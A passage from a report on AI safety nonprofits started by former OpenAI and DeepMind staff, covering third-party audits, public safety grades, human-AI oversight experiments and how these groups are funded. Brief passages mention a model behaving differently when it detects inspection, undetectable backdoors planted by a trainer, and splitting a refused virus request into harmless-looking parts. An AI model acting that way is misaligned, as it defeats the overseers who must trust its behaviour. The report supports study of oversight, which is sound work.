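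AVERI's early technical work includes BenchRisk, which McGregor helped develop to assess the quality of benchmarks used to test AI. An auditor could apply it to a company's confidential tests and report on their quality without revealing their contents. AVERI staff also helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators that AVERI helped found. Brundage calls AEF-1 a "bronze standard" and wants a "gold" one that would specify, for example, when a company should let auditors see how it trains its models and whether they should have to view that information on site.

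By April, Brundage was also making the case to lawyers. In the Lawfare podcast episode *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed weaknesses in California's and New York's frontier AI laws and AVERI's argument for auditing companies as well as individual models.

AVERI still needs someone to demand audits. Brundage has suggested that businesses might insist on them before buying AI, or insurers before covering it. Investors also have a motive, because a safety failure could lower a company's share price and lead to lawsuits. In other industries the demand has often come from a disaster, and AVERI hopes to have auditors ready before one happens in AI. For his launch post, Brundage had AI systems score how much outside scrutiny various technologies had faced. The scores usually jumped after an accident that killed many people or rose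 slowly over decades. He warned readers not to take the details seriously, and estimates from chatbots are poor evidence, but the pattern is familiar from aviation and medicine.

### Adler, Hedley and Guidelight

The founders of Guidelight both worked at OpenAI, but apparently not at the same time. Hedley was a policy and ethics adviser in 2017 and 2018, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit. Adler worked there from late 2020 to November 2024, first on product safety and then on the evaluations of dangerous capabilities described earlier. In 2025 Hedley helped organize "Not For Private Gain", the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, and Adler signed it. Guidelight therefore seems to have come from the alumni network that formed around OpenAI's broken promises, more than from friendships made at work.

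Hedley's other jobs were closer to effective altruism. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, started in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions about subjects such as AI, also got much of its early money from Open Philanthropy. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, grew out of the movement. Hedley seems to have taken these jobs after working at OpenAI, so they do not count as prior ties, and Hedley's path looks like the reverse of Christiano's and Kokotajlo's. Adler has no obvious prior tie.

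Adler had already been asking OpenAI to prove its safety claims in public. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had reduced ChatGPT's mental health risks and would soon allow erotica for adults. Adler replied in a *New York Times* essay that people should not simply take the company's word, and asked it to publish regular figures showing whether the problems had declined. Guidelight applies a similar idea to the whole industry. It sets out what a responsible developer should do, then grades each company using public information.

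This differs greatly from an AVERI audit because the grader uses only public evidence and does not need the company's permission. The company cannot delay the work, choose who does it or redact parts of the report, and anyone who disagrees with a grade can check the same documents. But even AAL-1, the lowest of the four levels, requires some non-public information, so these grades fall below it. Brundage, Adler and their colleagues call assessments based on public information "valuable but insufficient". Such information seldom shows exactly how a company ran its tests or whether it left out bad results.

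### What public grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and the top grade in five of the six categories. OpenAI led in the other, risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the French company Mistral came last. Three companies failed: xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

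Seven outside reviewers gave these grades using 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They worked mostly from policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, but the institute also sent the nine companies a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and all three companies that failed were among them.

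A company that ignores a safety survey may well be careless about safety too, but a careful company that published little would also get a low grade. More worryingly, a company can improve its grade by publishing a better policy without following it. Guidelight's grades have the same weakness, however well its founders understand the companies. They are probably most useful for showing that a company has failed to publish something or has gone back on a public commitment, and are much less useful for showing that a company is safe.

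Grades can have some effect even without an inspection. Companies compete for staff and customers who may care about safety, and a ranking gives a company's own safety team something to show its executives. Meta's rise in the ranking might be an example, but it could have had other causes.

### Do insiders write better standards?

Experience at a lab should help someone write a standard, because they are more likely to know what it should require. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see release checklists, records of how staff escalated concerns, and figures on how a company divides its computing power. An outsider might not know that some of these exist. Someone who has worked on a release can also tell which rules would slow a company down without making anyone safer.

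But a person can learn a lot of this without working at a frontier lab. Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that having a million documents helps an auditor no more than having none. He said auditors mainly need access to people, and an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. The assurance levels already include interviews, and AVERI's "dream teams" partly meet the need for a wide range of skills. It's hard to say how much of this former lab employees contributed, since most of the paper's 48 authors came from elsewhere.

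Insiders may also bring the industry's assumptions with them. Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, raised a version of this objection in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Chiodo said that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticize people who have almost become their friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". They were discussing Anthropic's plan, not AVERI or Guidelight, but Brundage and Adler spent years as OpenAI employees and were more immersed in the company than an embedded auditor would be.

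Some features of the assurance levels fit this worry. The recommended minimum, AAL-1, is what the paper calls the peak of current practice, so a company already working with outside testers might meet it with little change. Auditors would judge a company partly by its own policies and by the industry's best practices, which the companies largely set. Harm that a company has knowingly approved, such as the military use of its models, also doesn't clearly fall under any of the four kinds of risk. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging harm, and some of the former employees in *New York Magazine* also objected to it.

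The paper partly answers these concerns. It recommends that auditors choose their own tests and measures rather than only confirm those a company has selected. It treats AAL-1 as a starting point, and AAL-2 would require more than companies usually allowed at the time. The paper also proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. These would apply to auditors but not to people who write the standards, so they would not cover Brundage's present job. Several AI companies have offered AVERI free use of their models.

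Guidelight's founders might instead be biased against OpenAI. Both publicly opposed its restructuring, so the company could attribute a low grade to that dispute. Readers can check whether a particular grade is fair because the evidence is public. It is harder to check whether the standards put too much weight on the faults that former OpenAI employees know best.

Another way to avoid the industry's framing is to take the criteria from somewhere else. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Borrowed criteria make it harder for AI companies to argue that a common safety practice is unreasonable, but they can miss what is unusual about AI. For example, a model, unlike an aircraft, might behave differently when it recognizes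 that it is being inspected. A good standard probably needs authors from both inside and outside the AI industry. AVERI's mixture of lab veterans, product testers and academics is closer to that than Guidelight's two founders, who come from the same company.

Other critics are more concerned with what happens after standards are written than with who writes them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe. She wants audits that can change how companies behave, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Insurers, customers and governments might support AVERI's audits by refusing to deal with unaudited companies, but they may not do so, and Guidelight can put pressure on companies only through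 publicity.

Companies also still choose who examines them. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that safety claims rested entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors they had selected. It proposed an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questioned whether this approach would produce meaningful oversight, and Edwards had already warned that redaction decisions would be political and commercial. At AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues would forbid auditors to take payment from the companies they examine, but companies could still pay at the two levels the group recommends for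 now.

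## Other nonprofits from DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the founders described so far came from OpenAI, and Christiano, Kokotajlo and Brundage had ties to effective altruism before they worked there. The founders of three nonprofits that started in 2026 came from engineering, academic computer science and speechwriting, and none has an obvious prior tie to the movement.

### Sampura Research

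Rishub Jain spent about seven years at Google DeepMind, most of them on projects such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. His website lists that work and earlier research on robots that play games with children, but no effective altruist organization. In 2023 he moved to DeepMind's safety team and began working on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check AI systems' work as it becomes too long or difficult for them to judge.

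In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and AI check facts better together. Paid online raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of its usable answers that agreed. When that confidence was 62 percent or lower, the combined system used the raters' majority verdict instead of the AI's.

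| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, on average | 75.1 percent |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6 percent |
| AI alone | 87.7 percent |
| AI when confident, raters otherwise | 89.3 percent |
| The same, with raters shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3 percent |

The raters could improve the result only on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of those and the raters on 71.3 percent, so the gain across the whole set was

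(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

Showing the raters search results and quotations brought the gain to 3.6 points, which removed almost 30 percent of the AI's errors. Also showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them trust the AI too much. After the raters had practiced for a while, even the evidence stopped helping.

The small improvement over AI alone discouraged some of the team. Jain thought there was much more to explore, but his colleagues disagreed, and he left the team. He continued the work in his spare time through SPAR, a training program. In *Human-AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, a funding appeal he wrote while still at DeepMind, he described leading 25 advisers and mentees and putting in $2,000 of his own money.

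Jain left DeepMind in May 2026 and founded Sampura with Joshua Jacob, who had also worked there. Jain had taken part in a union drive at DeepMind and joined colleagues who were warning about military uses of AI. Sampura has the broader aim of overseeing much more capable models, whatever harm they might do.

Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) described Sampura's project as a counter to companies that use AI to oversee AI. Sampura plans to build a "judge" in which an AI might assess most behavior and call in a person when it is unsure. Jain thinks a model is less likely to learn to exploit gaps in its oversight if people take part from the beginning. Sampura also plans a leaderboard comparing hybrid judges with people alone and AI alone.

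Its first results show how hard this will be. In Jain's earlier SPAR project, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgments gained only 0.4 points over AI alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues then tried a wider range of methods in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), using 3,957 questions on topics such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. They collected judgments from 416 people and took the majority of three judgments for each question.

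Two quantities determine how much people could add:

- the *opportunity*, the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong
- the *risk*, the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right

With Anthropic's Sonnet model, the opportunity was 12.7 percent and the risk 15.5 percent. Sonnet alone scored 65.3 percent, so a system that always knew whom to believe would have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 percent, while one that always believed the people would have scored 65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5 percent. The difficulty is therefore telling the two kinds of disagreement apart. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings, and on average the result was 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was better alone. Even that overstates performance, because for each combination they picked the rule that had done best on the test questions.

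AI help often made people less useful as a check on AI. Raters who saw three possible answers from Sonnet correctly answered 20.6 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7 percent for raters without help. They also recognized fewer unsafe plans by AI agents. The comparison was not a clean experiment, so the help may not have caused the whole difference, but the earlier DeepMind study also found that people defer to an AI's verdict.

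Pairing people with a model still had more potential than pairing Sonnet with Gemini, which suggests that people catch some mistakes that a second AI would miss. But Shi and colleagues chose tests on which AI scored below 70 percent, so the potential is probably smaller on ordinary tasks. They have not released the human ratings, which makes the results hard to reproduce. They also acknowledge that they had no ethics review or explicit consent procedure for the raters, which a university would normally require.

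Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, has a different objection to the plan. She thinks the industry already relies too much on general benchmarks and wants tests suited to particular uses of AI, much as regulators approve a drug for a specific illness and dose. Sampura's own data partly support her view. Showing raters three answers improved their accuracy by more than 30 points on a test of bias but reduced it by 26 points on a test of factual knowledge, so one overall score would be a poor guide to accuracy on either test. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI, but they don't want to assume this from the start.

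Jain's SPAR work does not count as a prior tie, because he had been at DeepMind for years when it began. Sampura does have a funding tie, because Coefficient Giving funds it. It is also already connected to other groups in the field, since its October paper has one senior author at Resolution and another at the UK AI Security Institute.

### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in August 2026. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan are academic cryptographers, and Goldwasser shared the 2012 Turing Award. Kalai is a computer scientist known for work on machine learning theory.

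Kalai is RESI's only connection to a frontier lab. SCAI's *Adam KALAI* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as an OpenAI research scientist specializing in AI safety and ethics. In July 2026, a month before RESI started, his own website still described him as working at OpenAI. It is unclear whether he has since left. RESI is therefore on the roster only provisionally, since it would not qualify if he stayed at OpenAI.

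Its approach comes from cryptography. In 1982 Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined precisely what makes a code secure. Roughly, an eavesdropper with limited computing power should learn nothing from an encrypted message that they couldn't have worked out without it. Researchers could then prove that a particular code met this definition, as long as a certain mathematical problem was hard to solve. RESI wants to do the same for AI by first defining a safety property and then designing systems whose guarantees people can analyze before use.

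This differs from the work of METR and AVERI, which look for problems in systems that already exist. Tests can find failures but cannot rule out a whole class of them. For example, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a "backdoor" in it that no feasible amount of ordinary testing would reveal. A backdoor is a way to change the model's answers at will.

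RESI also wants to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine systems. For instance, a model might refuse to write a computer virus but agree to write each of its parts for a user who asks for them separately. Each answer would look safe on its own, but together they would give the user a virus.

Defining safe AI may be the hardest step, because the definition might have to mention what people value, unlike the definition of a secure code. Even a perfect proof would protect nobody if the definition were wrong. RESI expects some attempts to fail and thinks that a proof of impossibility can show how to restate a problem. Its website describes mechanisms it will develop, so there is not yet much to judge.

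ARC is the most similar to RESI, since it also looks for mathematical guarantees and Christiano also studied theoretical computer science. But Christiano came to AI safety through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and effective altruism, while RESI's founders came through decades of academic research. So if the two groups agreed on what can be proved, that would be better evidence than agreement between Christiano and Kokotajlo.

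None of RESI's three founders has an obvious prior tie to the movement. Kalai's SCAI profile lists one outside project, an effort to decode how sperm whales communicate. RESI has at least a slight further connection with OpenAI. One of the two donors named on its donation page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, is Adrien Ecoffet, who has done alignment research at OpenAI.

### The Center for Tomorrow

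Dex Hunter-Torricke is the only founder here who worked in communications. He started at the United Nations, then became Google's first executive speechwriter and Facebook's first head of executive communications, according to Connected Life Summit's *Dex Hunter-Torricke*. He later worked for Elon Musk at SpaceX and joined DeepMind in 2023. TIME reports that he decided to leave in October 2024 and that a noncompete agreement then kept him off the job market for a year. On February 17, 2026, he launched the London-based Center for Tomorrow.

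He told TIME that the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had deeply disappointed him. He had spent months preparing for it at DeepMind, but felt the companies had steered it toward speculative and technical risks and away from AI's effects on societies. A Google spokesperson replied that the summit had led to important conversations and safety frameworks. Many effective altruists would make almost the opposite complaint, that governments pay too little attention to the technical risk of losing control of AI.

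Hunter-Torricke's launch essay, *Another Future is Possible*, argued that AI is on course to worsen inequality, political instability, climate change and conflict between countries, and that societies have about ten years to change direction. It proposed sharing the gains from AI internationally through something like a new Marshall Plan. The center plans to do research with universities and run workshops and simulations for people in many kinds of work. It accepts no money from large technology companies.

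TIME called this "mostly a plan to make a plan", which seems fair. Hunter-Torricke admitted he did not know the answers to most of the questions he raised. His position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is also unclear. He told TIME that it would not work at scale, but his essay recommended it "in many contexts" and said it would probably need vast international cooperation. In September he was urging charitable donors to act before governments panic, according to Philanthropy Australia's *Don't wait for the panic* (2026). So far the center's main public output seems to be his speaking and writing.

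Hunter-Torricke is the clearest example of a founder from outside effective altruism. There is no sign of an earlier tie to the movement in his career, and some of the center's first money came from a businessman whose niece he married. But the center qualifies as an AI safety organization only if the term covers harm from job losses and political upheaval, not just loss of control and catastrophic misuse. The definition therefore affects how closely the founders seem to overlap with effective altruism, which did much to make the narrower set of risks a field of research.

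### Palisade and the Collective Intelligence Project

Because Jeffrey Ladish was a consultant and not an employee, Palisade Research does not qualify, and the roster has no confirmed founder from Anthropic.

The Collective Intelligence Project is a closer call. Saffron Huang worked at DeepMind before founding it with Divya Siddarth, so it meets the employment condition. But its main aim is to give the public more say over how technology develops. In 2023, it worked with Anthropic to have about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for a chatbot. That work concerns whose values an AI follows more than whether it is safe, so this report leaves the project out. Someone who thinks public control is the best protection against dangerous AI could reasonably include it.

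### Why OpenAI has produced more founders

The table lists each nonprofit under every lab where one of its founders worked. Beth Barnes and Geoffrey Irving each worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so their nonprofits, METR and Resolution, appear twice.

| Lab | Started 2021–25 | Started or launched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ARC, METR, AI Futures Project, AVERI | Guidelight, Resolution, RESI (provisional) |
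| Google DeepMind | METR | Sampura, Center for Tomorrow, Resolution |
| Anthropic | None | None |

OpenAI is well ahead overall, but almost all of its lead comes from the earlier period. In 2026 it is tied with DeepMind if RESI counts and behind otherwise. The numbers are so small that one more founder would change the comparison, and the explanations that follow are partly conjecture.

Company size does not explain the difference. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, and DeepMind had well over 2,000. The number of safety staff matters more, but Kokotajlo put OpenAI's AGI safety staff at about 30 before the 2024 departures, and DeepMind probably had a similar number, though that is a guess.

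Conflict over safety explains why people left OpenAI better than it explains why they founded nonprofits. Jan Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point, as Fortune (2024) reported, but he went to Anthropic instead of founding a nonprofit. Christiano left mainly to do theory. Brundage wanted, among other things, to work on problems that affect the whole industry, which is difficult for an employee of one company. Of the nonprofit founders who came from OpenAI, Kokotajlo best fits the description of someone driven out by conflict, and Steven Adler partly fits it.

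A public quarrel can still help someone who has already decided to start an organization, since journalists and donors understand what leaving OpenAI in protest means. Departures from DeepMind have been quieter, but this may be changing. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in July 2026 over Google's defense agreements, and employees in London are trying to unionize. If conflict does produce founders, more should come from DeepMind in the next few years.

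Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened the equity of departing employees who criticized it, which should have discouraged them from founding nonprofits. DeepMind's staff should find it easier to plan their departure, because they receive stock in Google's parent company and can sell it on the open market once it vests. Equity might do more to explain the absence of founders from Anthropic, because many of its employees hold valuable shares in a private company and cannot freely sell them.

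OpenAI's location probably gives it some advantage. It is based in San Francisco, close to ARC, METR and many of the field's researchers in Berkeley. California law also voids nearly all noncompete agreements, while British courts enforce those they consider reasonable. Hunter-Torricke had to wait a year, but Jain left DeepMind in May and had announced Sampura by late August, so not everyone has to wait that long. It is also not clear that a noncompete would usually stop someone from starting a charity.

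Safety researchers in London could also join the UK AI Security Institute instead of founding an organization. Irving went there from DeepMind and was its chief scientist, according to Reed's introduction to an interview with him. He might have founded a nonprofit two years earlier if the British government had not created the institute.

The most likely explanation for OpenAI's long list of founders is whom it hired, though this is still a conjecture. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and attracted people who already cared more about the effects of AI than about building a product. For Christiano and Brundage, and for Kokotajlo, who joined later, starting a nonprofit was partly a return to an earlier career. Jain, by contrast, had been an engineer at DeepMind for years before he took up safety. If this is right, OpenAI's early recruiting explains the number of founders as much as anything that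 happened to people once they were there.

If the same explanation held for Anthropic, it should also have produced founders, because it has hired many people with similar backgrounds. But Anthropic is younger, and people who joined it because they thought it was the safest lab may have been slower to give up on it. Chance could also explain much of the gap. If ten safety researchers had left Anthropic, and each had the one-in-ten chance of founding a nonprofit estimated earlier for OpenAI, the probability that none would found one is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With twenty departures, it would be about 12 percent. Several of Anthropic's best-known departures, including those of Joe Benton and Shaya Zarkesh, also happened only about three months ago.

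## Who pays for the first years

A researcher who leaves a lab loses a large salary well before a new nonprofit can pay one. Founders tend to live on savings at first, then look for a small grant in their own name, then win a larger one that lets them hire, and finally add donors so that losing one funder would not close the organization. Not everyone on the roster went through all of these stages. Funders rooted in effective altruism (EA) are involved in most of them.

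### Before there is an organization

Founders who live on savings don't need anyone to approve a proposal. Christiano probably lived on savings in the months between leaving OpenAI and announcing ARC, and Jain paid for some of his early research himself. Lab employees can usually afford to do this for a while, though shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash.

A personal grant comes next, paying for one person's time or computing while they work out whether their idea deserves an organization. *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a one-year salaried job for someone at this stage who wants to start an organization or project in AI governance and safety. Residents typically receive £70,000 to £113,500 in London, or $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington. Partner funders add about $150,000 to test the idea, and GovAI introduces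 the resident to donors, possible co-founders and early hires.

GovAI can also help arrange a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that handles a project's payroll, accounting and legal compliance while the project is being set up. ARC did much the same for Barnes's evaluations team. GovAI takes no stake in whatever the resident starts, and it considers a deliberate decision to start nothing a reasonable result.

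GovAI advertised the job in July 2026, too late to help most of the founders on the roster. It would probably suit a lab researcher who has never raised money better than someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had already led several teams. GovAI also lists organizations it would like to see created, including one that quickly drafts "proto-standards" for frontier AI and one that tests models just below the frontier. A founder with no ties to effective altruism would gain some there, because GovAI began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

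### How Sampura and AVERI got started

Jain first planned to work as an independent researcher and mentor younger scientists. He asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses. Jake Mendel, a program officer on its technical AI safety team, said Coefficient encouraged Jain to submit a more ambitious proposal. Jain did, and Coefficient agreed to fund 18 months of work. By late August 2026, Jain and Joshua Jacob had raised $6.5 million for Sampura, and donors had pledged another $4.2 million.

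Without that encouragement, Sampura might have been one person with a computing budget. Coefficient's stated reason was that few experienced scientists do safety research independently of the companies. If such people are scarcer than money, a researcher from DeepMind can receive much more than they ask for. But this also gives a few program officers considerable influence over which lines of research become institutions. Jain's former colleagues at DeepMind had doubted that his line of research was worth pursuing, and Sampura's first results have been weak, so Coefficient was mainly backing Jain himself.

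Brundage also got his first funding before he had a plan, through a grant from Halcyon Futures to work out what to start after he left OpenAI. Halcyon is a nonprofit that looks for people with established careers who might found AI safety organizations, and supports them with early grants and advice. It also has a related venture fund. Halcyon's founder, Mike McCormick, later joined the board of AVERI, the organization Brundage started.

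By its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which was meant to cover 14 staff for two years, Fortune reported. The budget works out at

$13 million / (14 × 2) ≈ $464,000 per staff member per year,

which has to pay for everything the institute does, not only salaries. At that rate the money already raised would support the seven people AVERI had at launch for more than two years, or a full staff of 14 for about 14 months.

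Brundage wrote that no donor provided most of the funding. Besides Halcyon and Coefficient, the donors included Craig Falls, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup program Y Combinator. Another donor, Fathom, is a nonprofit that wants governments to authorize private organizations to verify the safety of AI systems. Some current and former employees of frontier labs also gave, but no executives did. Brundage told Fortune that these donors were "people who know where the bodies are buried" and who wanted more accountability.

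Some of these donors have reasons to support AVERI that are unrelated to effective altruism. Fathom's proposal would be easier to carry out if AVERI made audits rigorous. The AI Underwriting Company, another donor, writes standards for AI and insures against its failures. Brundage said the insurer valued auditing as a way to check that companies meet those standards. Having a mix of donors keeps AVERI from depending on one funder's views, but it also means that one donor has a commercial interest in what auditors measure. No donor provides most of AVERI's funding, so it could probably afford to lose the insurer's support if they disagreed.

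Brundage took about 15 months to go from leaving OpenAI to a public launch, and Jain took about three months after leaving DeepMind. This doesn't necessarily mean that money had become easier to get, because Jain had a research project under way before he resigned, while Brundage was still choosing among possible organizations.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

Coefficient Giving works much like an ordinary foundation, with specialist staff who recommend grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses temporary panels and software. In its 2025 round, Jaan Tallinn expected to give away $34.92 million on the advice of twelve "recommenders", according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The panels recommended money for 89 organizations, about $390,000 each on average, and roughly 86 percent of the total went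 to work on AI.

Recommenders usually value each extra dollar to an applicant less than the one before. Suppose a recommender has $1 million to divide between two groups. The value of the next dollar to each, when the first has received *x* million dollars and the second *y* million, is

first group: 10 − 10x

second group: 5 − 2.5y

Money given to the first group initially does twice as much good as money given to the second, but the first group runs out of good uses for it at $1 million and the second at $2 million. The best division gives $600,000 to the first and $400,000 to the second. At that point, another dollar would produce 4 units of value in either group, so moving money between them would gain nothing.

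A funding round has several recommenders, who often disagree. The software simulates each of them spending a share of the budget according to their own estimates, taking into account what the others have given. An applicant therefore needs one enthusiastic recommender more than it needs a majority. This should help unusual projects that a committee might reject, but it also makes the choice of recommenders important. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six who agreed to be identified, including Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours and Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*.

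The AI Futures Project announced a $1.44 million grant from SFF in September 2025. Alexander's place on the 2024 panel illustrates how small the circle of advisers and applicants is, though it is not evidence that he had any part in that grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had a main track, a Freedom track and a Fairness track, each with its own panel. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), an organization's total was the sum of the amounts proposed by the three tracks and by a "synthetic mean" recommender, a composite of the human recommenders. Applicants who could not wait for the panels could request a speculation grant, which was awarded faster. Approval also guaranteed that all three tracks could consider the full application.

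SFF also introduced matching pledges that year, in which Tallinn promises to match what other donors give, up to a limit. METR's 2025 award was $120,000 outright and $428,000 in matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. Palisade Research, which narrowly missed the roster, received $10,000 outright and $1,123,000 in matching pledges. Such a grant gives a nonprofit a reason to find other donors, but it is less useful to a founder who has just left a lab and knows none.

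### What each nonprofit raised

The table lists the known early funding for each organization on the roster. The amounts cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to annual budgets.

| Nonprofit | Known early funding | Known donors | Largest donor's share | EA-rooted donor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.5 million in 2022, plus $1.25 million it decided to return | Open Philanthropy; FTX Foundation (to be returned) | Unknown | Yes, both |
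| METR | About $17 million in 2024; up to $548,000 from SFF in 2025 | Audacious Project donors; SFF; many foundations and individuals | Unknown | Some, but not the largest source |
| AI Futures Project | $4.49 million announced in September 2025 | SFF; private donors | SFF gave 32 percent of this sum | SFF yes; private donors unknown |
| AVERI | $7.5 million by January 2026 | Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and others | Under half | Coefficient yes; others mixed |
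| Guidelight | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sampura Research | $6.5 million, plus $4.2 million pledged | Coefficient Giving and unnamed others | Unknown | Coefficient yes |
| Resolution | $160 million | Coefficient Giving | All of this sum | Yes |
| RESI (provisional) | Unknown | Adrien Ecoffet and one other named donor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Center for Tomorrow | Unknown | A businessman related to the founder by marriage, among others | Unknown | No sign of one |

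Resolution's grant from Coefficient accounts for about 81 percent of the roughly $198 million in known funding, which excludes Sampura's pledges and the FTX money. Without Resolution, the largest source is the Audacious Project, with about 45 percent of the rest. The share of the field's funding that comes from effective altruists therefore depends heavily on whether one counts dollars or organizations.

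The sums were more modest a few years earlier. Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022 and another $1.25 million that November, to last two years. The second grant was for general support, so it could have paid for Barnes's team as well as Christiano's theoretical work. ARC had also received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. After FTX collapsed, ARC decided to return that money because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

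METR's largest known gift came through the Audacious Project, a funding program based at TED that gathers wealthy donors behind a few large projects each year. In 2024 the program raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the think tank RAND to test AI for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The program's donors include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, none of them rooted in effective altruism.

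METR has since added many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also takes money from Britain's AI Security Institute. METR remains connected to the effective altruism movement through SFF, Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, a German organization that recommends effective charities. It does not list Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though the list is incomplete.

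A reputation for raising money elsewhere can discourage some donors. When Barnes appealed for donations on the EA Forum and warned that METR had to compete with rapidly rising pay at the labs, one commenter replied that individual effective altruists should probably give to other groups. The commenter argued that the Audacious grant showed METR could attract donors from outside the movement, whose money would otherwise do less good by the movement's standards. This makes sense for a donor choosing among charities, but it means effective altruists may reduce their support for a nonprofit just as it becomes less dependent on them.

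The AI Futures Project sought a smaller amount. In 2025 it wanted $1.9 million to $4.7 million to continue through the end of 2026, depending on whether it made no new job offers or as many as five. SFF gave $1.44 million and private donors gave $3.05 million, which covered most of the target, and SFF promised to match the next $500,000, according to the AI Futures Project. Members of the public also gave, including one reader who sent $100 and then $102, which suggests that *AI 2027* reached people well outside the usual circle of donors.

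### Money from the labs' own success

Gifts from lab employees, like those to AVERI, used to be a minor source of funding but may soon become a major one. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity is worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many of the company's 5,300 employees also own shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts with stock. For some early hires, it contributed three dollars for every dollar they gave, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

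Anthropic itself plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. Little of this money may reach nonprofits like those on the roster. Olson reports that the company expects to continue much of its safety research internally and named AI's effects on jobs as a possible use for the fund.

Former employees who ask their old colleagues for money to audit the labs will have to compete with many other causes. Fortune (2026) described a campaign against factory farming by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who offered to match $250,000 in gifts. Donors claimed the full match in less than two days, and the campaign eventually raised $2.3 million. Patel and Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient's work on farm animals, also organized dinners at AI companies to discuss factory farming.

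The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the other large new source of funding. It owns 26 percent of the company, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion. In March 2026 its chair announced that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on disease, jobs, community programs and "AI resilience". *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) includes independent testing of AI models, stronger industry standards and basic safety research under AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads that program. METR, AVERI, Guidelight and ARC all do work of this kind.

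### The projection of $40 billion a year

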